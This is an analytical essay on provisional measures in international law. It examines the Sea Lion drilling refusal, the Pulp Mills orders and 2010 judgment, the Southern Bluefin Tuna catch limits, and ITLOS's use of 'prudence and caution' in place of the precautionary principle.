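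Britain opposed the request partly by arguing that an order would cause harm. Attorney General Ellie Reeves called provisional measures an "exceptional tool" and said that the islanders risked losing billions of pounds in revenue (Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General's introductory remarks to the International Tribunal*, 2026).

On 28 November the judges refused measures by 18 votes to 3 without deciding whether the situation was urgent. According to MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026), they held that even the environmental claim would require a decision on who owns the islands, a question UNCLOS does not govern. A state that requests measures under article 290 to protect the marine environment can therefore still lose if its claim depends on who owns the coast.

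Argentina might have struggled on urgency too. Britain had told the judges that drilling would not begin before 21 March 2027 and extraction not before March 2028, and the two governments were already appointing arbitrators. On the MOX reading, Argentina would have had to show that harm would occur before the arbitrators took office, quite possibly before any drilling began. Argentina says it will ask the arbitrators for new measures once they are in place. If they find jurisdiction, the period for judging urgency will run to their final award, which could well come after extraction begins.

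## When the evidence falls short: the Uruguay pulp mills

Twenty years before the Sea Lion case, Argentina lost a request for provisional measures over the Uruguayan pulp mills. The ICJ refused it on 13 July 2006 by 14 votes to 1, although Uruguay accepted that the court had jurisdiction over the river treaty and the judges recognised Argentina's concern for water quality. The main weakness in the request was Argentina's evidence of harm.

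### Two mills and a river commission

Under the 1975 treaty, a state planning works that could affect the river must first inform a joint body, the Administrative Commission of the River Uruguay. If the works could significantly harm the other state, the planning state must also notify it and negotiate. In October 2003 Uruguay gave an initial environmental authorisation to the Spanish company ENCE for a mill near the town of Fray Bentos, opposite the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. In February 2005 it authorised a second mill, Orion, a few kilometres downstream for the Finnish company Botnia. Argentina protested that Uruguay had bypassed the treaty procedure. A joint technical group met twelve times between August 2005 and January 2006 without reaching agreement.

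When Argentina sued in May 2006, ENCE had only prepared its site and had paused work for 90 days, while Botnia was building fast. Argentina wanted the court to suspend both authorisations, stop work on Orion and extend ENCE's pause. It also asked the court to order Uruguay to cooperate, take no further unilateral steps on the mills and avoid aggravating the dispute.

### What the two sides argued

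In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006), Argentina first made a procedural argument to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). It read the treaty as giving it the right to be notified before work began, to comment on the design, and to have the ICJ settle any disagreement before construction. It called Uruguay's resulting duty a "no construction" obligation and argued that once the mills were built, there would "no longer be any obligation to be discharged".

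Argentina also said that Uruguay was creating a fait accompli, since each month of building would make the choice of site harder to reverse, although nobody had finished reviewing the environmental impact. ENCE and Botnia had applied for loans from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies. According to Argentina, an April 2006 report by an independent group the corporation had appointed left many serious questions open. Argentina added that 90 per cent of fish production in the shared stretch of river came from the areas the mills would affect. It expected both mills to open before the court could give judgment. It also thought a pause was realistic, since Uruguay's president had asked both companies for one that March.

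Uruguay answered that regular monitoring since work began had detected no pollution from construction, and that the feared discharges could come only from a working mill. Orion would not start before August 2007 or the ENCE mill before June 2008, and each needed further permits first. If circumstances changed, Argentina could make a new request. Uruguay also claimed that the two foreign ministers had agreed in March 2004 that the ENCE mill could go ahead, which Argentina denied.

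Uruguay then argued that a suspension would probably put the whole of both projects at risk. The mills were the largest foreign investment in its history, and it valued their economic impact at more than $350 million a year, or 2 per cent of its gross domestic product.

Uruguay's last argument was that a suspension would decide the merits. It claimed a right to keep building until the judgment, and a halt would take that right away for good. But the same reasoning works against a refusal, because Argentina claimed a right to have nobody build until the judgment. To address this problem, Raymond Ranjeva, who voted with the majority, proposed that judges compare the purpose of the measures with the purpose of the case and dismiss any request that would amount to a provisional judgment, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of his declaration. The majority instead decided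 the request on harm and urgency.

### How the judges reached the refusal

The judges first considered the procedural rights. They left it to the merits stage to decide whether Uruguay had breached the consultation rules and whether the treaty contained a "no construction" obligation. These questions could wait because, even if Argentina was right on both, the judges were not convinced that the final judgment would be unable to remedy the breach.

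They then considered damage to the river and to the people living beside it, taking each stage of the projects separately.

| Stage | Position in July 2006 | Why the judges refused a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising the mills | Initial authorisations issued in 2003 and 2005 | Nothing showed that the decision itself posed an imminent threat of irreparable damage |
| Building them | Under way at Orion; only groundworks at the ENCE site | No proof of irreparable damage to the environment, or of a present threat of irreparable economic damage; a pause would not reverse the economic losses Argentina alleged |
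| Operating them | Orion due in August 2007, ENCE in June 2008 | No evidence so far that the pollution would be irreparable; in any event, the threat was not imminent |

The judges therefore had two grounds for refusing the request as it concerned the mills' operation, and the one about timing is the weaker. They had defined urgency as a need to prevent irreparable prejudice before the final decision. But on the day they refused the request, they gave Uruguay until 20 July 2007 to file its written defence, so Orion was almost certain to start up before any judgment. If a start-up 13 months away was not imminent, the judges must have been using a shorter period than their definition implied.

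The Court's reasoning on the evidence is harder to fault. The 1975 treaty did not forbid every discharge into the river, and the commission was responsible for limiting pollution. Argentina therefore had to show that these mills would cause lasting damage despite the permits and limits that Uruguay and the commission could impose. In July 2006, its evidence was an unfinished review and a list of concerns.

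The judges refused the remaining measures because of Uruguay's assurances. At the end of the hearing, its representative repeated that Uruguay intended to comply fully with the treaty and offered continuous joint monitoring with Argentina. The judges recorded both statements in the order and saw no need to order cooperation as well. In their reasoning, they stressed that both states had to consult through the commission, but Argentina did not get a binding order to cooperate like those Ireland and Malaysia had obtained from ITLOS.

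### The dissent

A state with no judge of its nationality on the ICJ may appoint a judge for the case. Argentina appointed Raúl Vinuesa, who cast the only vote against refusing its request for provisional measures.

Vinuesa (2006), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*, agreed with much of the majority's view, including that Argentina had not proved authorising and building the mills had by themselves already caused irreparable harm. But he rejected the idea that building was a "neutral or innocent step", because a company builds a mill to run it.

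On urgency, Vinuesa relied on an earlier ICJ case. In 1991 Finland asked the court to stop Denmark from building a bridge over the Great Belt strait, arguing that the bridge would obstruct its right of passage. The court refused because Denmark had assured it that nothing would physically block the channel before the end of 1994, and the judges expected to decide the case by then. Uruguay had given no assurance that the mills would stay closed until the judgment, so by the same reasoning Vinuesa concluded that Argentina's request was urgent.

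He also complained that the majority had rejected Argentina's evidence without explaining how it had weighed the documents. The complaint is fair, because the order deals with the pollution evidence in a single sentence. But his standard seems too easy to meet. He thought Argentina needed to show only a reasonable basis for uncertainty about the mills' probable effects, which he called a direct application of the precautionary principle. An applicant could show this for almost any large factory whose environmental review is incomplete.

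His proposed order was more modest than his reasoning. It would have suspended construction only until Uruguay notified the court that it had met its treaty obligations. Uruguay could have shortened the halt by consulting properly, which makes the economic cost much easier to defend than that of a halt lasting until judgment.

Vinuesa's objections point to a problem of timing. Judges can find the harm too distant while a project is under construction, but by the time it is ready to operate, the site is fixed and the money is spent. The court said Argentina could return with new facts, but the International Court of Justice's online overview of the case, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, lists no second request from Argentina. A request in mid-2007 to delay Orion's start-up would have come in time to protect the water, provided Argentina had better evidence by then,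 but too late to give Argentina a say over where the mill stood.

### Uruguay's request over the bridge blockades

On 20 November 2006 groups of Argentine protesters blocked the route to the bridge at Fray Bentos, which, according to Uruguay, normally carried 91 per cent of its exports to Argentina. Nine days later Uruguay made its own request for provisional measures, asking the court to order Argentina to take all reasonable steps to clear the roads. It said that the protesters wanted to force it to abandon Orion, that the Argentine government was allowing the blockade, and that the blockade would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in trade and tourism.

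Argentina replied that the roadblocks were sporadic and that it was trying to persuade the protesters rather than repress them. It also argued that the rules of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, governed freedom of trade and transport, and that a Mercosur tribunal had already ruled on roadblocks that September.

On 23 January 2007, in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, the International Court of Justice refused Uruguay's request for measures against the roadblocks, again by 14 votes to 1. The Court accepted that it had jurisdiction, because Uruguay claimed a right to go on building the Orion mill until the final decision, and that right was part of the case even though Argentina had brought it. But construction had advanced significantly despite the roadblocks, and Argentina said 70 per cent of the planned work was done. The Court did not decide whether the roadblocks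 were damaging Uruguay's economy, because the right at stake was the right to build the mill.

Uruguay had also asked for an order not to aggravate the dispute, and argued that the court could grant it even without a threat of irreparable damage. The judges observed that their earlier orders of this kind had always accompanied other measures. Because they were ordering nothing else, they refused this request too.

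Each government changed its position on urgency between the two requests to suit its case. In June 2006 Uruguay said the danger was remote because the mills were not yet running. In December it told the judges to look at how imminent the harmful activity was, "not necessarily the harm itself", which was close to Argentina's earlier argument about construction. The judges rejected this argument from both governments.

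In his dissenting opinion, Judge ad hoc Torres Bernárdez (2007) agreed that the court had jurisdiction but disagreed with its refusal to order provisional measures. Uruguay had appointed him, so in each order the only dissenter was the judge chosen by the losing side.

### Building "at its own risk"

In refusing provisional measures in July 2006, the judges warned that by going ahead with the mills Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks relating to any finding on the merits". They quoted the court's Great Belt order, which had left open a later finding that a state must stop, modify or dismantle unlawful works. For that reason, they said, the mills could not amount to an accomplished fact. Uruguay had made a similar argument, saying that it had chosen to build and accepted the risk of having to dismantle the mills.

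In principle this is a sensible substitute for a suspension, because the respondent keeps working but cannot later plead the cost of what it has built. However, judges may not be willing to order a state to pull down a finished factory.

ENCE announced in September 2006 that it would not build at the planned site. Botnia finished its Orion mill, which began operating on 9 November 2007. When the Court delivered its judgment on 20 April 2010, the mill was producing over a million tons of pulp a year, according to MercoPress' *Uruguay's and Argentina celebrate Court's ruling on pulp mill dispute* (2010).

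In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. Uruguay had issued the initial authorisations without first informing the commission, had not properly notified Argentina, and had let work begin while negotiations continued. Argentina was therefore partly right about the "no construction" obligation, which applied until the negotiations ended but not while the court heard the case.

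Argentina lost its pollution claim by 11 votes to 3. It had tested the river's water, sediment, fish and clams and reported contaminants and abnormalities. The judges found no clear evidence linking these to the Orion mill, and held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

Argentina still asked the court to have Orion dismantled, quoting Uruguay's own acceptance of the risk. It also argued that the judges should assess the burden of dismantling as of the date the case began, because Uruguay had known since then that Argentina wanted the work stopped. Uruguay wanted them to assess it as of the date of judgment. If judges use the later date, a state makes dismantling look more disproportionate the longer it keeps building.

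The International Court of Justice held that dismantling the mill was not an appropriate remedy, because Uruguay had breached only procedural duties and had been free to build once the negotiations ended. The Court considered its declaration of the breach sufficient satisfaction and refused to compensate Argentina for the losses it claimed in tourism and agriculture. It also saw no reason to order Uruguay to cease the breaches, because they had already ended.

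The outcome casts doubt on the court's 2006 reasoning. The judges had refused to suspend construction partly because they thought they could remedy a procedural breach in the final judgment. Their eventual remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. Argentina had predicted that a finished mill would leave no obligation to discharge, and that is close to what happened.

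The refusal looks much better on the question of pollution. A suspension until judgment would have stopped work on the mill for almost four years, and after more than two years of operation Argentina could not show that the mill's discharges were harmful. The 2010 judgment therefore never tested the warning where it would matter most, in a case where a finished project turns out to be polluting unlawfully.

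Judges and lawyers still disagree about how much freedom the treaty left Uruguay. Payne (2011), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, notes that Judge Leonid Skotnikov thought Uruguay had to abandon the project or refer it to the court. She contrasts this with the 1957 Lake Lanoux arbitration, in which the tribunal held that France had to consult Spain about using a shared river but did not need its consent. Skotnikov's reading would make Orion itself the product of a continuing breach, which is a stronger argument for dismantling it. But the judges, including Skotnikov and Vinuesa, unanimously rejected Argentina's remaining claims, including dismantling.

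## Limiting the activity: southern bluefin tuna

Seven years before the ICJ refused to stop the pulp mills, ITLOS put binding limits on a fishery even though its judges could not say which side's scientists were right. Australia and New Zealand had an advantage that Argentina lacked, because Japan agreed with them that the tuna stock was already in a very poor state. They disagreed about whether Japan could safely catch more.

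### The fishery and its quotas

Southern bluefin tuna can grow to two metres and 200 kilograms and live for 40 years or more. They form a single stock that spawns in one area south of Java. The young fish swim down the west coast of Australia, spend their summers in its coastal waters and move into the deep ocean in winter. Australian boats mainly netted juveniles near the coast. The species does not live in Japan's own waters, and Japanese boats fished for it on the high seas with longlines, which carry many baited hooks. According to the hearing record (ITLOS 1999), Australia's agent William Campbell said that one fish could sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

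Large-scale fishing began in the early 1950s, and catches peaked at over 81,000 tonnes in 1961. Japan, Australia and New Zealand agreed their first joint limit in 1985, at 38,650 tonnes a year, and had cut it to 11,750 tonnes by 1989. Japan's share was then 6,065 tonnes, Australia's 5,265 and New Zealand's 420. The early limits barely restrained Japan, because even after a large cut in 1988 its share was well above what its longline fleet could catch.

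The 1993 convention turned these yearly deals into a permanent system. Its commission, advised by a scientific committee, aimed to restore the parental stock (the fish old enough to breed) to its 1980 level by 2020. But the commission could decide only by unanimous vote, and the committee could make recommendations only by consensus.

The commission kept the 1989 figures every year until 1997, although Japan wanted more. In 1995 Japan asked for another 6,000 tonnes, an increase of more than half, and in 1998 for at least 3,000. The members could not agree and set no limit for 1998 or 1999. Australia and New Zealand kept to their old quotas and argued that all three states had accepted those quotas until the commission replaced them. Japan replied that a quota bound only the members that had consented to it. Japan's view fits a body that decides by unanimity, but it means that any member can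 escape the limits by refusing to renew them.

### Japan's experimental fishing programme

Scientists estimated the size of the stock largely from how many fish commercial boats caught for a given effort. These catch rates did not cover waters where the boats did not fish, so scientists had to assume how many fish were there, and different assumptions produced different totals. Japan's programme was meant to measure the density of fish in these unfished areas. A high density there would mean that the stock was healthier than the more pessimistic estimates implied.

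Australia and New Zealand did not oppose experimental fishing in principle. In 1996 the commission adopted rules that allowed experimental catches above the normal limit if the members agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The rules also required the members to design the programme together and not to jeopardise the 2020 goal. Australia and New Zealand rejected Japan's proposals because they thought the proposals did not meet these rules.

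They also suspected Japan's motives. In October 1995, after failing to get its extra 6,000 tonnes, Japan proposed an experimental quota of 6,000 tonnes and said it could reduce this if the ordinary limit rose by the same amount. Campbell cited the episode as a sign of commercial fishing in disguise. It is good evidence that Japan wanted more tuna, but a programme can make money and still produce useful data.

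Japan ran a pilot programme from 10 July to 31 August 1998 and caught 1,464 tonnes on top of its old quota. *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, an article by Moritaka Hayashi, a member of Japan's delegation at the hearing, gives Japan's reasons for acting alone. Japan believed that neither Australia nor New Zealand had fairly considered a joint programme. Because there was no agreed catch limit for 1998, Australia had also refused to sign the agreement that would have let Japanese boats fish for other species in its waters and use its ports.

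Australia and New Zealand protested, and the three governments spent February to May 1999 trying to design a joint programme with the help of independent scientists. On 26 May Japan told the other two that it would catch about 1,800 tonnes if they agreed to its programme by 31 May. Otherwise it would start the programme on 1 June and catch about 2,000 tonnes. Each figure could vary by 20 per cent either way.

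The main obstacle was how to divide the experimental catch, not its total size. According to Japan's counsel Matthew Slater, Australia and New Zealand were prepared to accept 1,200 to 1,500 tonnes a year, shared in proportion to the national quotas. That would have given Japan's boats roughly 620 to 775 tonnes, but Japan wanted them to take the whole experimental catch.

Japan started fishing on 1 June, in the first of three annual programmes. It planned to catch 2,000 tonnes, nearly five times New Zealand's whole quota and worth $30 million to $50 million on the Japanese market. Japan then offered mediation. Australia and New Zealand agreed on condition that Japan stop the programme by 5 July and that the mediation move quickly, but Japan refused. On 14 July Japan offered arbitration under the 1993 convention, again without stopping the programme, and the next day Australia and New Zealand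 began proceedings under UNCLOS. When the judges asked about the six weeks between the start of fishing and the lawsuit, Campbell said the applicants had spent them protesting, consulting ministers and trying to settle.

### What the scientists agreed on and what they disputed

James Crawford, counsel for Australia, told the judges that they did not need to settle the scientific dispute because the agreed facts were enough. He read out six points from the commission's own recent reports: the parental stock was low; its level caused concern; rising catches of juveniles would leave fewer young fish to join the parental stock, a process called recruitment; countries outside the commission were catching more; forecasts of the stock over 20 years covered a very wide range; and the committee's forecasts between 1982 and 1993 had been consistently too optimistic.

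According to Campbell, scientists commonly treat a stock as seriously overfished when the parental stock falls below 20 per cent of its original size, and estimates for southern bluefin tuna were typically between 6 and 12 per cent. Campbell also put recruitment at about a third of its 1960s level.

The parties disagreed about the stock's future. Japan believed that the stock was recovering from its low point and that the commission could therefore raise the quotas and still reach its goal. Australia and New Zealand saw no reliable sign of recovery. Part of the dispute was about the age at which the fish begin to breed, which Japanese scientists tended to put at eight years and Australian scientists at twelve or more. If the Japanese scientists were right, young fish would join the parental stock sooner and the stock would recover earlier.

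The two sides also disagreed about how far to trust commercial catch rates. Crawford pointed out that a thousand hooks in 1969 counted the same in the models as a thousand in 1999, although boats now had satellite positioning, sea temperature data and better gear. If boats get better at finding fish, their catch rates can hold steady while the stock shrinks. According to the ITLOS record of the afternoon sitting, he showed the judges seven forecasts from the 1980s of a rapid recovery in Canada's northern cod. The fishery collapsed in 1992, which he said cost the Canadian government about three billion Canadian dollars.

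The tuna forecasts had a poor record too. In 1995 Japan predicted that the parental stock would return to its 1980 level within three or four years, but it had not done so by 1999. Australia made a similar mistake in 1991, when it predicted recovery in five years. These errors are a good reason not to increase catches based on another optimistic forecast, though they do not show that the stock was about to collapse.

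Japan's better argument was that its programme added little to the total catch. It put the worldwide catch at about 16,500 tonnes a year and said that Australia and New Zealand were blaming the entire risk of collapse on this small addition. Its 1999 programme would end on 31 August in any case, so an order to stop would save at most a few hundred tonnes. Japan also offered to give up future quota if the dispute settlement process found that its programme had put the stock's recovery at risk. It argued that a catch it could offset in this way did not threaten irreparable harm, especially as Australia and New Zealand were themselves asking for an offset.

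Crawford replied that the total catch had risen by about 22 per cent between 1997 and 1998, and that Japan's experiment accounted for 43 per cent of the increase. Japan's planned catch for 1999 was also similar to that of each of the largest newcomers to the fishery, Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan.

Crawford mainly argued that the two possible errors were unequal. If Japan was right and the judges restrained it, Japan would merely catch the extra fish later. If Australia and New Zealand were right and the judges did nothing, the extra fishing might contribute to a collapse, after which a promise of future quota would be worthless because there would be no fish to repay it with. The argument is persuasive for a stock this depleted, although it depends on the extra catch making a real difference. Crawford did not quantify that difference, which would have been hard given the wide range of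 the forecasts.

### How the judges heard the evidence

Both sides filed written scientific reports. Tom Polacheck and Ann Preece were among the scientists who wrote for the applicants, and Douglas Butterworth of the University of Cape Town wrote for Japan. John Beddington, a professor at Imperial College London, was the applicants' expert witness.

Slater began by questioning Beddington's independence, in a preliminary examination that Crawford called unusual in an international tribunal. Beddington said that the applicants' lawyers had contacted him in mid-July, and that Australia's agent had sent him the scientific documents. He had seen a draft of the Australian scientists' paper and asked them to clarify points in it. He had not modelled fish stocks himself for about ten years. Slater contrasted him with the independent scientists whom the three governments had jointly chosen for the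 commission. Thomas Mensah, the tribunal's president, replied that an expert could be independent without having been among them.

Crawford then asked Beddington what he would advise a government responsible for this stock. Beddington said he would cut catches and not raise them again until there was clear evidence of recovery. He did not base this advice on the precautionary principle, and said that if he had, he would have expected a deeper cut. He also disputed Butterworth's view that most of the fall in recruitment had already happened, because the latest data showed recruitment still declining along with the parental stock.

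His evidence on Japan's programme was more mixed. He thought it reduced the scientific uncertainty, but not by much. Under cross-examination he admitted that he had not studied in detail the work of the commission's independent scientists on the 1999 programme. He also agreed that it takes more young fish than adults to make up a tonne, and that the Australian fleet took most of the juvenile catch. The judges had no questions for him.

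Slater's questions made Beddington less credible as a critic of the programme's design, but they hardly affected his account of the stock, which rested mostly on findings that Japan had accepted in the commission. Beddington was the applicants' own expert, but his advice was awkward for them because he wanted lower catches overall and Australia was the second-largest of the three fishing nations. It gave the judges a reason to consider all three countries' catches.

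### From the evidence to the order

In paragraphs 71 to 85 of the ITLOS order, the judges began their reasoning on the stock by noting that both sides agreed it was depleted. They recorded each side's claim about the experimental catch without choosing between them. They then noted that commercial fishing would continue through 1999 and beyond, and that countries outside the 1993 convention were increasing their catches.

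The judges therefore called for prudence and caution, and told the parties to work harder to cooperate with the other fishing nations. Only after this did they address the uncertainty, which they wrote concerned which conservation measures to take, and they noted that the parties could not agree whether past measures had improved the stock. They then admitted, in the same sentence, that they could not conclusively assess the evidence and found that measures were urgent.

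The tribunal also stated that experimental catches should not push any state's total catch above the level last agreed for it, except under agreed criteria. Finally, it noted that Japan had promised to end the 1999 programme but had made no promise about later years.

The judges never found that Japan's experiment endangered the stock, and they did not explain why measures were urgent if they could not assess the evidence. Hayashi finds the reasoning hard to follow because the judges listed their considerations in short sentences without showing how one led to another. Most plausibly, they followed Crawford and relied on what the parties had agreed. When a stock is already at its lowest level and catches are rising, there is a case for holding the total catch steady, whatever the effect of one part of it. But a state in Japan's position could fairly complain that the judges did not state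 the last step in their reasoning.

### The six measures and the votes

The judges ordered six measures that would apply until the arbitral tribunal decided the case. The table combines the vote totals in ITLOS's *Tribunal Prescribes Provisional Measures* (1999) with the names recorded in the order.

| Measure, addressed to all three states | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Take no action that might aggravate or extend the dispute | 20–2 | Vukas, Eiriksson |
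| Take no action that might prejudice the carrying out of the final decision | 20–2 | Vukas, Eiriksson |
| Keep annual catches within 5,265 tonnes (Australia), 6,065 tonnes (Japan) and 420 tonnes (New Zealand), unless the three agree otherwise, and take account of the 1999 experimental catch | 18–4 | Zhao, Yamamoto, Vukas, Warioba |
| Conduct no experimental fishing unless the other two agree or the catch counts against the state's own limit | 20–2 | Yamamoto, Vukas |
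| Resume negotiations on conserving and managing the stock | 21–1 | Vukas |
| Try harder to reach agreement with the other countries fishing the stock | 20–2 | Vukas, Warioba |

The three catch limits add up to 11,750 tonnes, the last total the commission had agreed. The judges restored a figure that all three governments had once accepted, rather than working out a safe catch themselves, which would have required them to settle the scientific dispute. The order also changed who gained from deadlock. Until August 1999, Japan's view was that a failure to agree left it free to fish without a limit. Under the order, the old limits applied until all three governments agreed to change them.

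The limits on Australia and New Zealand cost those countries little, since they had kept to the same quotas throughout.

The applicants had asked for Japan to stop experimental fishing immediately, but the judges allowed it to continue in 2000 and 2001 if the other two governments consented or if the experimental catch came out of Japan's 6,065-tonne allocation. Without their consent, Japan could therefore collect the data only by giving up ordinary catch. Slater told the hearing that Australia had once estimated the cost of a research programme using commercial boats at about 9.4 million dollars, which it equated to 1,429 tonnes of fish. Extra quota was a convenient way to pay for research, and the order removed that option unless the other governments agreed.

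The judges wrote that the states "shall" respect the limits on catches and experiments, but used the weaker "should" for negotiations with each other and with other fishing nations.

The order could not bind countries outside the case. The judges had it sent to every UNCLOS member that took part in the fishery, but only for information. If Japan's estimate of the worldwide catch was right, the limits covered only about 70 per cent of it.

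### How the experimental catch counted

The limit on Japan's ordinary fishing in 1999 depended on how much Japan caught in its experiment. The table uses Japan's planned experimental catch of 2,000 tonnes, plus or minus 20 per cent. It compares the order with Australia and New Zealand's request to deduct the experimental catches of both 1998 and 1999 from Japan's quota. The last column assumes that Japan would have made the whole deduction in a single year.

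| Experimental catch in 1999 (tonnes) | Left for ordinary fishing under the order (tonnes) | Left under the applicants' request (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 4,465 | 3,001 |
| 2,000 | 4,065 | 2,601 |
| 2,400 | 3,665 | 2,201 |

In the middle row, Japan catches 2,000 tonnes experimentally, so it may catch only 4,065 of its 6,065 tonnes in its ordinary fishery. Without the order, it would have claimed the full 6,065 tonnes as well as the experimental fish, a total of 8,065. The last two columns always differ by 1,464 tonnes, the amount Japan caught in the 1998 pilot. The judges did not require Japan to reduce its later catches to make up for the pilot.

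By late August Japan might already have caught too much to stay within its 1999 limit of 6,065 tonnes. The judges seem to have allowed for this, because they told the states to take account of the 1999 experimental catch when calculating their catches for both 1999 and 2000. If Japan had caught 5,000 tonnes in its ordinary fishery and 2,000 in the experiment, for example, it would have exceeded the limit by 935 tonnes. Carrying that excess forward would have left it 5,130 tonnes for 2000. The judges gave no formula, so Japan could have argued that taking account of a catch did not mean deducting it tonne for tonne. That argument is weak, because the judges also banned experimental fishing outside the quota.

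### The judges who voted against

Judge Budislav Vukas of Croatia was the only judge to reject the whole order. He voted against all six measures, the requirement that the states report, and sending the order to the other fishing nations.

Gudmundur Eiriksson of Iceland also wrote a dissenting opinion, but he voted for the catch limits, the restriction on experiments and both calls to negotiate. He opposed only the two general measures, which do not mention tuna. His dissent therefore gave Japan no support on the question it cared about most.

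The catch limits drew the most opposition. Soji Yamamoto of Japan voted against them and against the restriction on experimental fishing. Lihai Zhao of China and Joseph Warioba of Tanzania opposed the limits but accepted the restriction on experiments. Warioba also voted against the call for agreement with other fishing nations. Choon-Ho Park of South Korea wrote a joint opinion with Yamamoto but voted for every measure.

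Japan's national judge voted with the majority on four of the six measures, and even the most contested measure passed 18 to 4. The judges were more divided over the order's legal basis, and several wrote separately about whether the tribunal had applied the precautionary principle.

### From the order to August 2000

The three governments' first compliance reports were due on 6 October 1999, and the judges authorised their president to ask for more information after that date. The judges did not appoint an inspector or ask the commission to verify the catches, so supervision depended on the governments' own reports.

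ITLOS's page on the case lists the pleadings, hearing records and judges' opinions but no compliance reports, so it doesn't show whether Japan stayed within 6,065 tonnes or how it counted its 1999 experimental catch. Japan undertook to finish that year's programme by 31 August before the order was made, so keeping that undertaking would be weak evidence that the order changed its behaviour. Whether Japan fished experimentally above its quota in 2000 is a better test. *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case*, on the New Zealand news site Scoop, describes the measures as having precluded such fishing until the case ended, but this establishes only Japan's obligation, not its actual catch.

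Japan took part in the arbitration but continued to dispute jurisdiction. It appointed Chusei Yamada as an arbitrator in September 1999, and consultations among the three governments then led to the appointment of the remaining members, including the American Stephen Schwebel as president. The arbitrators heard Japan's objection in Washington in May 2000. The catch limits remained in force until 4 August 2000, when the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction.

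## Deciding on disputed science: "prudence and caution" and the precautionary principle

In August 1999 ITLOS limited the tuna catch while admitting that it could not conclusively assess the science. Australia and New Zealand had relied on the precautionary principle, but the judges did not adopt it by name. They wrote that the parties should act with "prudence and caution", a phrase that ITLOS has repeated in several later orders but that has no settled legal meaning. A future applicant can use the phrase to win measures on incomplete evidence if it means the precautionary principle, but will need better evidence if it only describes how careful governments ought to be.

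### What the precautionary principle requires

Lawyers usually start from Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference. Under this principle, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Laing reproduced it in his opinion on the tuna order. The declaration is not a treaty and does not bind states by itself.

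Read literally, Principle 15 only prevents a government from dismissing a warning because the science is incomplete. The government can still decide that a measure costs too much or that the threat is not serious.

Some versions of the precautionary principle go further and treat uncertainty as a reason to act. Australia and New Zealand told ITLOS that when an action threatens serious damage and scientists are unsure of its effects, the principle "requires caution and vigilance in decision-making". The 1995 agreement on fish stocks similarly requires states to be more cautious when information is uncertain or inadequate.

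The most demanding version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. Normally a state that alleges harm must prove it, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the burden shifts, the state that creates the risk must show that its activity is safe, so inconclusive evidence counts against that state instead. Ireland argued for this version in the MOX Plant case.

Many lawyers prefer the term precautionary "approach", which sounds less like a binding rule. Laing thought the word gave ITLOS some flexibility and kept it from announcing new law too early. He also wrote that he could not tell from the materials before the tribunal whether the principle had become part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

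### What the applicants asked for and what ITLOS wrote

| Case | How the applicant argued | What ITLOS wrote in its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Southern bluefin tuna, 1999 | Requested a binding measure that the parties "act consistently with the precautionary principle" | The parties should act with prudence and caution to prevent serious harm to the stock |
| MOX plant, 2001 | The principle required the United Kingdom to show that no harm would arise, and could inform the assessment of urgency | Prudence and caution require the two states to exchange information about risks and devise ways to deal with them |
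| Johor Strait, 2003 | The principle must guide how states carry out their environmental duties | Prudence and caution require the two states to set up ways to exchange information and assess the risks of the works |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire, 2015 | Sought a halt to oil operations, partly to prevent serious harm to the marine environment | The parties should act with prudence and caution to prevent serious harm to the marine environment |

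ITLOS did not name the precautionary principle as the ground for any of these orders. In the tuna and MOX plant orders, the term appears only where the judges summarise what the parties requested or argued. The statement in the MOX plant order that the principle "has no application" on the facts is a summary of the United Kingdom's argument, which the judges neither accepted nor rejected.

The judges in the tuna case could have used the term "precautionary principle", which the two applicants had invoked since 31 August 1998. *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* reports that the applicants told Japan in diplomatic notes on that date that its pilot programme breached customary law, including the precautionary principle. They later asked ITLOS for five measures, one of which would have required the parties to follow the principle. The judges adopted versions of the other four, covering experimental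 fishing, ordinary catches, aggravation of the dispute and prejudice to the final decision. The nearest equivalent to the fifth is the sentence on prudence and caution, which the judges placed in their reasons, not among the binding measures, and softened with the word "should".

Tribunals have used the phrase "prudence and caution" in orders with very different results. In the 1999 order, it came shortly before binding catch limits. In the MOX order, the judges refused to suspend the plant, then used the phrase in their reasons for ordering cooperation. In Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire, according to the ITLOS press release, the special chamber used it after finding too little evidence of an imminent risk to the marine environment.

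A state that ignores the phrase "prudence and caution" may not be breaching any obligation, because Article 290 requires parties to comply with the measures themselves, and the phrase has always appeared in the reasons. Alberto Székely, the judge Ireland appointed for the MOX case, gave it more weight. In his separate opinion to the ITLOS order, he asked whether the United Kingdom could carry on in "total disregard" of the prudence and caution that the tribunal required. Legally, it probably could, provided it consulted Ireland as the binding measure required, though its conduct might count against it at the merits stage.

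### The argument that ITLOS applied the principle

All the elements of Principle 15 were present in the tuna case. The parties agreed that the stock was severely depleted, so there was a threat of serious damage. The judges acknowledged scientific uncertainty but ordered measures anyway. Their phrase "prudence and caution" also resembles the "caution and vigilance" in the applicants' definition of the precautionary principle. *Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention* suggests that acting with prudence and caution may be equivalent to applying a precautionary approach.

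The French versions give the argument some support. ITLOS's French press releases on the tuna order (*Affaires du thon à nageoire bleue*) and the MOX plant (ITLOS, 2001) both use the words "prudence et précaution". The French name for the precautionary principle is "principe de précaution", which ITLOS's *Usine MOX* (2001) uses when it summarises Ireland's argument. A French reader therefore sees a link that the English wording hides, although "précaution" is also an everyday French word for care. The French text of the MOX order is as authoritative as the English, but only the English text of the tuna order is authoritative.

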